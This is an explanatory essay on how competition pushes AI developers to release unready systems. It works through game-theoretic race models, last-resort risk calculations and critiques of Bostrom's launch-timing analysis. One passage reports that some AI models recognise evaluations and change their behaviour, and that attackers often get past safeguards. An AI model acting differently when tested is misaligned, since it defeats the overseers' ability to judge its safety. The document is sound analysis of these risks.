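# Race Dynamics and the Premature Release of AI Systems

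## What is a premature release, and what pushes developers towards one?

A release is premature when a developer, whether a company or a state, deploys an AI system before it has good reason to think the system is safe enough. The usual explanation is competition. Testing takes time, and a developer that takes that time may lose to one that doesn't. A race is a contest of this kind in which being first brings a large advantage and each competitor can move faster by giving up safety. The leader is the competitor closer to a working system, and the trailing side is the one behind it.

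Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and researchers studying AI races borrow from that work and from models of arms races. They also consider the possibility of a disaster, such as loss of control of an AI system, that harms every competitor and not only the one who caused it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked under what conditions a state will use a risky technology before it has learned how to make it safer. The same question applies to companies.

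### Forms of release

A developer that launches a system publicly through a chatbot or a paid programming interface keeps possession of it, so it can add safeguards later or withdraw the product. Launches often happen in stages. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving models to selected partners first and slowing the release of some of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

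A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the model. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to get around its safeguards. Because the copies cannot be recalled, *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, recommends that developers open a model only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year in late 2025. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may therefore soon appear in an open-weight model, which cannot be withdrawn.

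A system can do harm before any customer uses it, because developers use their newest models for their own coding and research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards. Internal use is very important in a race because a leader may gain most from a system it never sells, by using it to build the next one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use ("state hazard") from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows ("step hazard"). The term premature release covers only state hazard, since a developer can incur step hazard without releasing anything.

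### What "unready" means

Readiness is a matter of degree. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, but what counts as sufficient is a judgement. An internal group of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation, management approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision, so the people who judge whether a model is ready also face competitive pressure.

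Readiness also depends on evidence. In aviation and nuclear power, operators write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as something the company is still working towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Tests also give incomplete evidence. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. In the tests that the *International AI Safety Report* reviewed, sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. A system can be dangerous even if it passes its tests, and a developer may be unable to show that a harmless system is safe.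 Whether a release was premature depends on the evidence at the time, so a release that turns out well may still have been premature.

Formal models replace all this with a probability of disaster. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. The models also include how much risk a developer will accept. A developer afraid of losing may accept a 10 percent risk that it would have refused without a rival. If the standard for "safe enough" loosened with that fear, no release would ever count as premature. The sensible standard is the one a careful developer would apply if it had no rival.

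### Pressure, preemption and desperation

The most familiar motive is everyday competitive pressure, which leads a developer to cut testing to keep its place in the market. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one company testing less to improve its expected position and the others doing the same to keep theirs. They all end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same relative positions, though none of them expected disaster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the older example of the Ford Pinto. Ford planned to design and build the car in 25 months while imports were reducing its sales, and the car's petrol tank could explode in a rear collision. Caution does slow developers down. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

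The strength of this pressure is less certain. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were probable, but this was one person's remark, not a finding of the panel. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) reasonably objects that competition need not reduce safety, since liability and the commercial value of a reliable product give companies reasons to be careful. That objection is weakest for rare and enormous accidents, which customers cannot observe in advance and whose damages no company could pay.

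Preemption means acting earlier than one would like in order to act before a rival. It depends on beliefs about the rival's timing, and a developer in the lead can feel as much pressure to preempt as anyone. One reason to preempt is to win, but Stafford and colleagues point out that a competitor may also release a risky system first to stop a rival from releasing a riskier one. A developer who cares about safety is open to this reasoning, perhaps more than one who does not, and two developers who each believe the other is careless can both decide to release early. Good information about a rival's plans would sometimes remove the motive to preempt.

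A developer who expects to lose may release a system prematurely as a last-resort gamble, accepting a high risk of disaster for a chance of winning. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who put the chance of losing control of a weaponised AI at 10 percent, and the chance of losing a war without it at 99 percent. If the leaders regard defeat as the end of everything they care about, they may accept the 10 percent risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control when falling behind seems unacceptable. The wartime example is incomplete as a calculation, because it omits the chance that the leaders use the AI, keep control of it and still lose the war.

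### Sotala's list

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), the researcher Kaj Sotala argued that confinement helps only if every group that builds a dangerous AI wants to confine it. He was answering the common reassurance that developers will keep such a system confined. He listed four reasons why a group might deliberately set its system free, and one of them is desperation.

Economic benefit or competitive pressure may push developers to release an AI system. A company whose rivals let AI systems run their business may have to do the same, and startups have more reason to try it than established firms, which stand to lose more from a malfunction. Sotala observed that large losses do not necessarily deter companies, since algorithmic trading continued after a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Developers may also have ethical reasons, since a designer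 might think that an AI has a right to act autonomously, or come to see it as something like a child. They may be confident, rightly or wrongly, that the system is safe. Finally, they may release it out of desperation, a possibility Sotala supported with an argument from the economist James Miller about people who are close to death or losing a war.

Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* summarises a 2018 version, which adds criminal and terrorist reasons and keeps desperation separate. Neither version lists preemption, which would fall under competitive pressure. Separating desperation from confidence is valuable because better evidence could change the mind of a confident developer, who releases a dangerous system by mistake, while a desperate one may already judge the danger correctly. Confidence is also a bigger problem than it looks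 when several groups have similar systems. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the least risk-averse group may then decide the outcome for everyone, for instance by publishing a model with biological research capabilities that most of the others would have withheld.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory studies situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. A game lists the parties, the choices open to each, and each party's payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how good the party considers the result. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, though it may be an outcome that no party likes.

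Two games dominate the debate about AI races. The numbers below come from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay that illustrates both games with nuclear weapons. In the first game, a side that builds weapons loses 1, but takes 2 from the other side if it builds alone. In the second, "racing" means launching a strike. The victim can always retaliate, but less effectively if both sides struck.

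| What sides A and B do | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B waits | +1 | −2 |
| A waits, B races | −2 | −5 |
| Both race | −1 | −4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B waits, A gets +1 by racing and 0 by waiting. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by waiting. The same is true for B, so both race and get −1, although both would have preferred to wait and get 0. In the stag hunt, each prefers to wait if the other waits and to race if the other races, so both waiting and both racing are equilibria. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

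The two games differ in what an agreement to wait would need. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to break it even when they trust each other, so they need a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise to wait believable because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the breaker worse off. Players in a stag hunt mainly need assurance that the other side is waiting too. AI companies have begun to speak of "pacing", which means holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match. Whether one company's pacing gives a rival reason to slow down or to overtake depends on which game they are in. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for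 a stag hunt. Much of the disagreement is about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be compared with losing. In this simple form, neither game has a leader or a trailing side, so neither can represent desperation.

### Why a shared disaster weighs too little

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) says that deploying a new technology often brings "private benefits and broadly distributed risks". Suppose three companies each have a business worth 100. One of them can release a system early, which would take 2 from its rivals and add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that wipes out all three. Its own expected loss from the added risk is 1, so it comes out ahead by 1 and releases. The three companies together have an expected loss of 3, because the gain of 2 was only a transfer between them. The company releases because it counts its own expected loss in full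 but leaves out everyone else's.

Gan calls this the hazard externality and separates it from the contest for the prize. In a model of three companies passing through a period of very rapid AI progress, the period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common limit on research. Racing adds to the risk of catastrophe, and the split between the externality and the contest depends on the assumptions. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 65 percent of the added risk on average. If the chance is 25 percent, the contest explains 44 percent and the externality explains the majority. These figures are illustrative. Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the companies put half their computing power into research, so the contest's share is whatever the other forces don't explain. The comparison also leaves out losses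 to people who own no part of an AI company, who are nearly everyone a disaster would harm.

A developer's restraint may also reduce risk less than it seems to. If a rival is likely to release a dangerous system anyway, waiting removes only the risk from the developer's own system.

### The safety-performance trade-off and enmity

At a given level of knowledge, a more capable or earlier version of a system is also more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) includes this safety-performance trade-off in its model of military technology, and most such models include it in some form. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system works with probability s and causes a disaster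 with probability 1 − s.

In a model by Stafford and colleagues, a developer chooses between versions of a technology. One case is a developer at the middle of three levels of knowledge whose rival has not yet released anything. With values from the paper's numerical examples, a weaker version that the developer understands well causes a disaster 5 percent of the time, fails harmlessly 50 percent of the time and wins 45 percent of the time. The strongest version it can build fails harmlessly only 5 percent of the time. If that version carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, it wins 75 percent of the time. The developer can also wait. Its options improve as it learns, and at the highest level of knowledge it can no longer cause a disaster.

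Which option a team prefers depends on how much it minds losing. Enmity, written e, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues introduced it on a scale where 0 means that a team does not care who wins and 1 means that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. In the version by Stafford and colleagues, winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. Enmity includes anything that makes losing worse, such as bankruptcy, and not only hatred of the rival. Stafford and colleagues expect Britain to take few risks to beat the United States to a new weapon and Russia to take more. Both papers leave out values above 1, which would mean that a team preferred a disaster to a rival's victory.

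A simplified calculation shows how the two quantities work together. It assumes that the rival wins after a harmless failure, whereas in the full model the race would continue. The expected loss is then 0.05 + 0.5e for the weaker version and 0.2 + 0.05e for the strongest, and the two are equal when e is one third. If e is lower, the developer does better with the weaker version. If e is higher, it does better with the strongest version, even though that version is four times as likely to end in disaster.

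## When is releasing an unready system a rational last resort?

On desperation, Sotala cites an argument from economist James Miller's *Singularity Rising* (2012). As Sotala reports it, setting a dangerous AI free is rational for someone who is close to death from illness or defeat in war, cares mainly about surviving, and prefers a small chance of rescue to near-certain death.

Most developers that fear losing a race would still have something left if they lost. A company may go bankrupt and a state may lose territory, but their leaders usually survive, so if an unready system caused a disaster, they would lose something they would otherwise keep. Whether they should gamble on releasing it depends on how bad defeat would be, how likely it is, and what the system can do.

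### The risk a losing developer would accept

The payoffs are again 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, where e is enmity. If waiting guarantees that a rival wins, the developer's payoff from waiting is −e.

Releasing the unready system can end in a disaster, with probability d, or in a harmless failure, with probability f. After a harmless failure the rival wins, as it would have done anyway. Otherwise the system works and the developer wins. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the expected payoff of release:

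(−1 × d) + (−e × f) + 0 × (1 − d − f) = −d − ef

Release is better than waiting when −d − ef is greater than −e, which rearranges to:

d < e(1 − f)

The right-hand side is the highest risk of disaster the developer would tolerate. The factor 1 − f is the chance that the release changes the outcome, for better or worse. If half of such releases fail harmlessly (f = 0.5), a developer with e = 0.3 tolerates a risk of up to 15 percent, and one with e = 0.6 tolerates up to 30 percent. At a 30 percent risk, the second developer has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so it would be releasing a system that is more likely to cause a disaster than to succeed.

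In Miller's case, e = 1 and the condition becomes d < 1 − f, which holds whenever there is any chance of success. Someone who thinks their own death is as bad as anything the AI could do would accept a 49 percent risk of disaster for a 1 percent chance of rescue, with a 50 percent chance of harmless failure.

Expressed as odds, the same condition is that release is better when d/w is less than e/(1 − e), where w is the chance of winning. Harmless failures don't affect the comparison because they leave the developer where it would have been without releasing. A developer with e = 0.3 accepts odds of disaster to winning of up to 3 to 7, and one with e = 0.9 accepts up to 9 to 1. The limit rises steeply as e approaches 1, so small differences in how leaders judge defeat matter most when they already think it terrible.

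A developer that is sure to lose can also favor a milder gamble. In the earlier example based on Stafford and colleagues, the weaker version of the technology had a 5 percent risk of disaster and a 45 percent chance of winning. If e exceeds 0.1, the developer does better by releasing that version than by waiting.

### When defeat is uncertain or the rival is dangerous

Now suppose that waiting leaves a 50 percent chance of avoiding defeat, and that avoiding it is as good as winning. The expected loss from waiting falls from e to 0.5e. If the developer keeps the same 50 percent chance after a harmless failure, the tolerated risk also halves, from 15 to 7.5 percent at e = 0.3. This is because a successful release prevents a defeat that would have happened only half the time, while a disaster is as bad as before.

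The halving depends on whether a harmless failure uses up the developer's remaining chance. If it does, perhaps because customers or allies give up on the developer, the tolerance at f = 0.5 falls to zero. Releasing then leads to defeat half the time, as often as waiting does, and adds a risk of disaster.

The rival's system may also be unready. Suppose it carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, and the developer can prevent its release by winning the race. If the developer waits, its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8e, or 0.44 at e = 0.3. Half of that is 0.22, so the tolerated risk rises from 15 to 22 percent. The developer gives up less safety by gambling, because a disaster might happen even if it waited.

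| What happens if the developer waits | Tolerated risk at e = 0.3 | At e = 0.6 | At e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival certainly wins, without a disaster | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| The developer has a 50% chance of avoiding defeat | 7.5% | 15% | 25% |
| The rival's release carries a 20% risk of disaster | 22% | 34% | 50% |

All the figures assume that half of releases fail harmlessly, which is why none can exceed 50 percent.

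Even a developer with no interest in winning (e = 0) can have reason to release an unready system if its rival's system is dangerous. When the rival's system carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, this developer tolerates a risk of up to 10 percent, because a success would prevent the rival's release. When a developer does mind losing, its decision to release can increase the total risk. If the developer with e = 0.3 releases at its limit of 22 percent, and the rival releases after a harmless failure, the total chance of disaster is 32 percent, compared with 20 percent if the developer had waited.

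Miller has gone much further with the idea that a disaster may happen anyway. In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked him why investors would fund an artificial general intelligence (AGI) project, meaning one to build AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, if it had a decent chance of destroying everything. Miller compared the project to a mine that probably contains a precious metal but may also contain a monster able to destroy civilisation. One investor's refusal hardly matters, since someone else will supply the money or another company will dig. A self-interested investor therefore weighs a significant possible profit against only the change their own investment makes to the chance of destruction, which for most investors is close to zero.

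He added that a more dangerous plan can be easier to finance. If a company will probably fail, investors prefer other shares. But if it adopts a plan with the same chance of success under which failure destroys humanity, its shares are unlikely to do worse than any others, because no other investment pays off in the futures where the company fails. Under the last-resort condition, by contrast, turning harmless failures into disasters makes a release less attractive to a developer, except at e = 1, where a harmless failure is as bad as a disaster.

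The economist Robin Hanson objected that Miller had assumed a single firm would build a whole system and remake the world overnight. Hanson expected an industry in which each firm improves a small part of the product. Miller conceded to Muehlhauser that his analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks such a sudden change sufficiently unlikely, but he considered it a significant possibility. The argument also suits a small investor much better than a developer, because the investor can plausibly say that the mine will open regardless. A developer with a finished system decides whether to release it, and in the example above, releasing it raised the chance of disaster by 12 percentage points.

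### Ordinary death as the defeat to avoid

Even a developer with no rival can have a motive to gamble, because everyone alive expects to die eventually and a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent that. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if they consider only the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom, who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps adding up.

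His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence cured ageing, and death rates stayed at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. If the superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

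This is the same last-resort condition, with no harmless failures. Winning means 1,400 more years of life, and the disaster is immediate death. Someone who instead dies after 40 years loses 1,360 of the 1,400, so e is 0.97. If winning gave only 60 years, e would be one third. On Bostrom's main assumptions, nearly everyone is like Miller's dying person, including the young and healthy. A person with 60 years left would tolerate a risk of almost 96 percent, and a person with five years left would tolerate more than 99 percent. If winning added only 20 years to each life, the limits would be 25 and 80 percent. The high tolerance comes mostly from the size of the prize, which is also the most speculative number in the calculation.

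A real developer could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, people die during the wait, at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, but each year of waiting also reduces the risk of disaster by a fixed proportion. Waiting is best until another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than would be lost to that year's deaths. By his formula, that point comes when the risk is down to about 19 percent if it falls by 10 percent a year, and about 3 percent if it falls by half each year. Starting from a 50 percent risk, the best delays are 9.4 and 3.9 years, respectively. If research makes no progress, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives immediate launch as the best choice even at a risk of 95 percent, because waiting would not reduce the risk.

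Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore tries a version in which each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many, later years count for less, and life after a successful launch is twice as good as now. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, it is still best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 21 percent.

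Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time needed to build a capable system from a pause before its full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, since researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. In one scenario the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year and 5 percent a year after that. If the system starts with a 5 percent risk, the best pause is 3.6 months. If it starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. Both pauses end exactly when progress slows. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards a capable system and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it widely.

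A race makes the second half of this advice hard to follow. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead to take extra precautions, partly because such a pause needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also writes that current leads are a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would outlast them. Developers in a close race could therefore hurry as advised but be unable to take the pause that makes the launch safer.

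The motive also differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. So an ageing or ill executive may have a personal reason to release early that the company's younger staff and customers do not share. Affection for others can weaken that reason. For example, an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake.

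### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this analysis is reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to the far larger number who might live in the future. He also objects that Bostrom counts mainly people's well-being and hardly considers their preferences, though many people care about what happens to humanity after they die. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to back that guess, but Bostrom's remark about the coin flip lends it some support.

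The surgery analogy is weakest on consent, the subject of Häggström's complaint. A heart patient decides about their own operation, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom has answered similar criticism by saying that one can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who ought to make it. That is true, but a developer who used the result to justify acting alone would have skipped the question of who ought to decide.

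Bostrom's general reply is that the analysis is deliberately partial. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that other important factors affect which timing is best overall, and the conclusion states that the paper does not support any particular policy. He has also told critics that he does not defend this standpoint as the correct one, but considers it worth studying as one component of a wider moral view. He added that the 97 percent figure is the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and that it does not mean such a risk is acceptable.

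Häggström expected such a reply and called it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He worries that politicians or AI executives will take the bold version literally. The charge is partly unfair, since Bostrom states his restriction in the subtitle and again before the first calculation. But the restriction affects how much risk seems acceptable. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk of extinction to be read more generally as the expected share of the population that dies. A 50 percent chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of half of humanity, although in the second case the survivors could rebuild and have children. Anyone who cares about those later generations should tolerate much less risk. As the paper notes, Bostrom himself found in earlier work that even very long delays can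 be worthwhile from that point of view if they make extinction less likely.

### How well the argument stands up

The last-resort condition is arithmetically sound, but it depends on beliefs that may be wrong, such as the belief that defeat is certain. Leaders who believe this when they have a 50 percent chance of avoiding defeat will accept twice the risk they should. Certainty is plausible for a patient with a terminal diagnosis, but much less so for a company, which can often survive in second place, or for a state that can still negotiate, find allies, or keep learning and release a safer system later. Even forecasts of death can change. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years without the help of superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching.

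*AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* describes how Miller had a stroke at 57 and found himself opposed to AI progress while needing it for his recovery. The cause lies so deep in his brain that surgery would be extremely risky. Without treatment, he has a few percent chance of another stroke each year. He leans towards leaving it alone, partly because AI may make safer treatments possible within a few years. He has the survival motive, but he is far from facing near-certain death, and a patient in his position has good reason to wait.

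Miller also fears outcomes worse than death, such as being conscious but paralysed and in pain, and he thinks a badly designed AI could make everyone suffer that badly. This weakens his original argument. If a disaster would be twice as bad as the death a person expects, e is 0.5 rather than 1. A tiny chance of rescue is then no longer enough, and success has to be more likely than disaster.

The unready system must also have a real chance of helping, which is doubtful for many of the people who would want it most. Bostrom expects that AI systems just short of AGI would be slow to reduce death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients. A full superintelligence might be quicker, but it would have to be very quick to help someone with months to live. A government losing a war needs a system that works almost immediately and follows orders. Poor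 control makes disaster more likely and success less likely, so the faults that make a system unready also make it a worse last resort. If defeat is likely but not certain, a small chance of rescue justifies only a limited risk. Someone with a 90 percent chance of dying, for whom a disaster is no worse than death, should accept at most nine chances of disaster for each chance of rescue. If the AI has a 1 percent chance of saving them, they should accept no more than a 9 percent risk of disaster.

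Finally, Miller's dying person has to ignore almost all harm to others. If they consider everyone else's deaths together exactly as bad as their own, a disaster is twice as bad as dying alone, and with f = 0.5 the tolerated risk falls from 50 to 25 percent. If they give each of eight billion strangers one millionth of the weight they give themselves, the strangers together count 8,000 times as much as the dying person, and the tolerated risk is about 0.006 percent. Some people may be that selfish, and the danger is greater where one person can act alone, but a release usually needs the agreement of several people, most of whom are not dying.

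Bostrom's version does not require selfishness, because success would save other people too. His result stays roughly the same if the decision-maker cares about everyone now alive, and changes much only if they care about future generations or about people's right to refuse the risk. Leaders who are losing a war may sincerely want to save their own population from destruction, and so see the gamble as a duty, while giving no weight to the people of neutral countries who would die if it failed.

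## How does a race lead developers to cut back on safety?

The last-resort condition assumes the rival's conduct is fixed. In a race, though, developers respond to each other, and when one gives up some safety to go faster, the others have a reason to do the same. In *Racing to the Precipice* (a 2013 technical report, published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016), Armstrong and colleagues worked out where this process stops.

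The full model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and m, and a safety level s, which runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). As outlined earlier, the team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' systems do no harm. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. These payoffs are the earlier ones with 1 added.

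The number m represents how much capability matters compared with cutting safety. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If m is 10, most differences in capability are larger than 1, so cutting safety rarely changes who wins. If m is 0.1, the least careful team nearly always wins.

### When nobody knows any capability

Suppose first that the teams don't know how capable any of them is, including themselves. They are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount, say 0.01. This has two effects on its expected payoff:

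- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/m. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth (1 − e)s, so each additional win is worth the difference, es. The gain is 0.01 × es/m.
- Its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The loss is 0.01 × 1/n.

The team goes on cutting as long as the gain is larger than the loss. But every cut also makes winning less valuable, because a winner with few precautions will probably cause a disaster. The cutting stops when es/m = 1/n, which gives

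s = m/(en)

or complete safety if m is at least en. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and m = 1.5, the equilibrium safety level is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If both teams were at complete safety, a team that cut its safety level by 0.01 would gain 0.0067 in expected payoff from a higher chance of winning and lose 0.005 from the added risk, so it would cut. If both were at 0.5, the same cut would gain only 0.0033, less than the team would lose. Both teams would be better off if neither had cut, because each would still win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.375 in equilibrium.

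### When each team knows its own capability

A team that knows its own capability x can choose its safety to match. Take two teams and suppose that safety rises in proportion to capability, so that s = ax. Scores are then (1 − a)x. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 overtakes any rival whose capability is higher by up to 0.01/(1 − a), and the chance that the rival is in that band is 0.01/((1 − a)m). Each additional win is worth eax. The added danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability x/m. The gain equals the loss when ea/(1 − a) = 1, so a = 1/(1 + e). The same steps with n teams give

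s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. In the example, each team's safety level is half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.3 has a safety level of only 0.15, and one with 1.2 has a level of 0.6.

The more capable team always wins, so the overall risk is the average of 1 − s(x) over the possible capabilities of the winner. The highest of n capabilities has the probability density nxⁿ⁻¹/mⁿ. Integrating from 0 to m gives

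risk = ∫ (1 − x/(en − e + 1)) × nxⁿ⁻¹/mⁿ dx = 1 − nm/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

as long as m is below en − e + 1. For the example this is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent. If m is larger, the most capable teams are completely safe, and the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)mⁿ).

### When everyone knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the trailing team would have to go down to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

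s = Δ/e

At this level the trailing team no longer gains by overtaking. A leader that tried to be safer would lose the race, but a leader whose lead is at least e can be completely safe. When e = 1, the trailing team gives up every precaution and still loses. It never causes a disaster itself, but it forces the leader to reduce its safety to the size of its lead, so a leader that is ahead by 0.1 has a 90 percent risk of disaster.

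The gap has the density n(m − Δ)ⁿ⁻¹/mⁿ, and averaging 1 − Δ/e over it gives, for m of at least e,

risk = 1 − m/(e(n + 1)) + (m − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)mⁿ)

If m is smaller than e, the last term disappears. The example gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.019, an average risk of about 52 percent. In one race out of nine the lead is at least 1 and there is no danger, while the risk in the other eight averages 58 percent.

### What makes the race more dangerous

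The formulas give the following risks for the example and for three variations that each change one number.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, e = 1, m = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Capability matters more (m = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| More teams (n = 5) | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The risk always falls as the importance of capability, m, increases. When m is close to 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that little could be done to change m, because it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggested directing research towards approaches in which teams gain little by being reckless.

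Lower enmity also reduces the risk in every case, and they proposed lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) used the model to study a promise to share extreme profits, which works by lowering enmity. But lower enmity doesn't always remove the danger. When teams know only their own capabilities, the two-team risk at m = 1.5 is still about 15 percent as e approaches 0. A team that hardly cares who wins would still rather win than lose to a less careful team, as in the earlier example of a dangerous rival.

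More teams increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability and when every team knows all of them. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams make the race more dangerous if m is low and less dangerous if it is high. At e = 0.5 and m = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

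Under other assumptions, adding competitors can reduce the danger in a wider range of cases. Polborn (2025) analysed competitors who pursue an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the group less reckless. The most reckless competitor determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. So the case for merging AI projects is stronger when merging reduces enmity between teams than when it only reduces their number.

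### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The most surprising result is that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where spreading true information causes harm.

A team that doesn't know its own capability expects to win as often as anyone else, so it has to take the danger of its own AI seriously. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it loses little by cutting safety. Its cuts also affect stronger teams. When each team's safety is half its capability, the scores are only half as far apart as the capabilities, so a team that makes a small cut overtakes twice as many possible rivals. In the example, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, no higher than the level every team chose when none knew its capability.

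Knowing rivals' capabilities can increase or reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/mⁿ as m grows. If all capabilities are public, the winner is reckless when the second team is close behind, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/m. For two teams with e = 1, doubling m from 3 to 6 reduces the risk from 15 to 4 percent when capabilities are private, but only from 30 to 16 percent when they are public.

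But when enmity and m are both low, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer, because trailing teams learn that the race isn't worth contesting. At e = 0.5 and m = 1.5, the lead is large enough for complete safety in 44 percent of races. The advice to keep capabilities secret therefore holds only for some races, and Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

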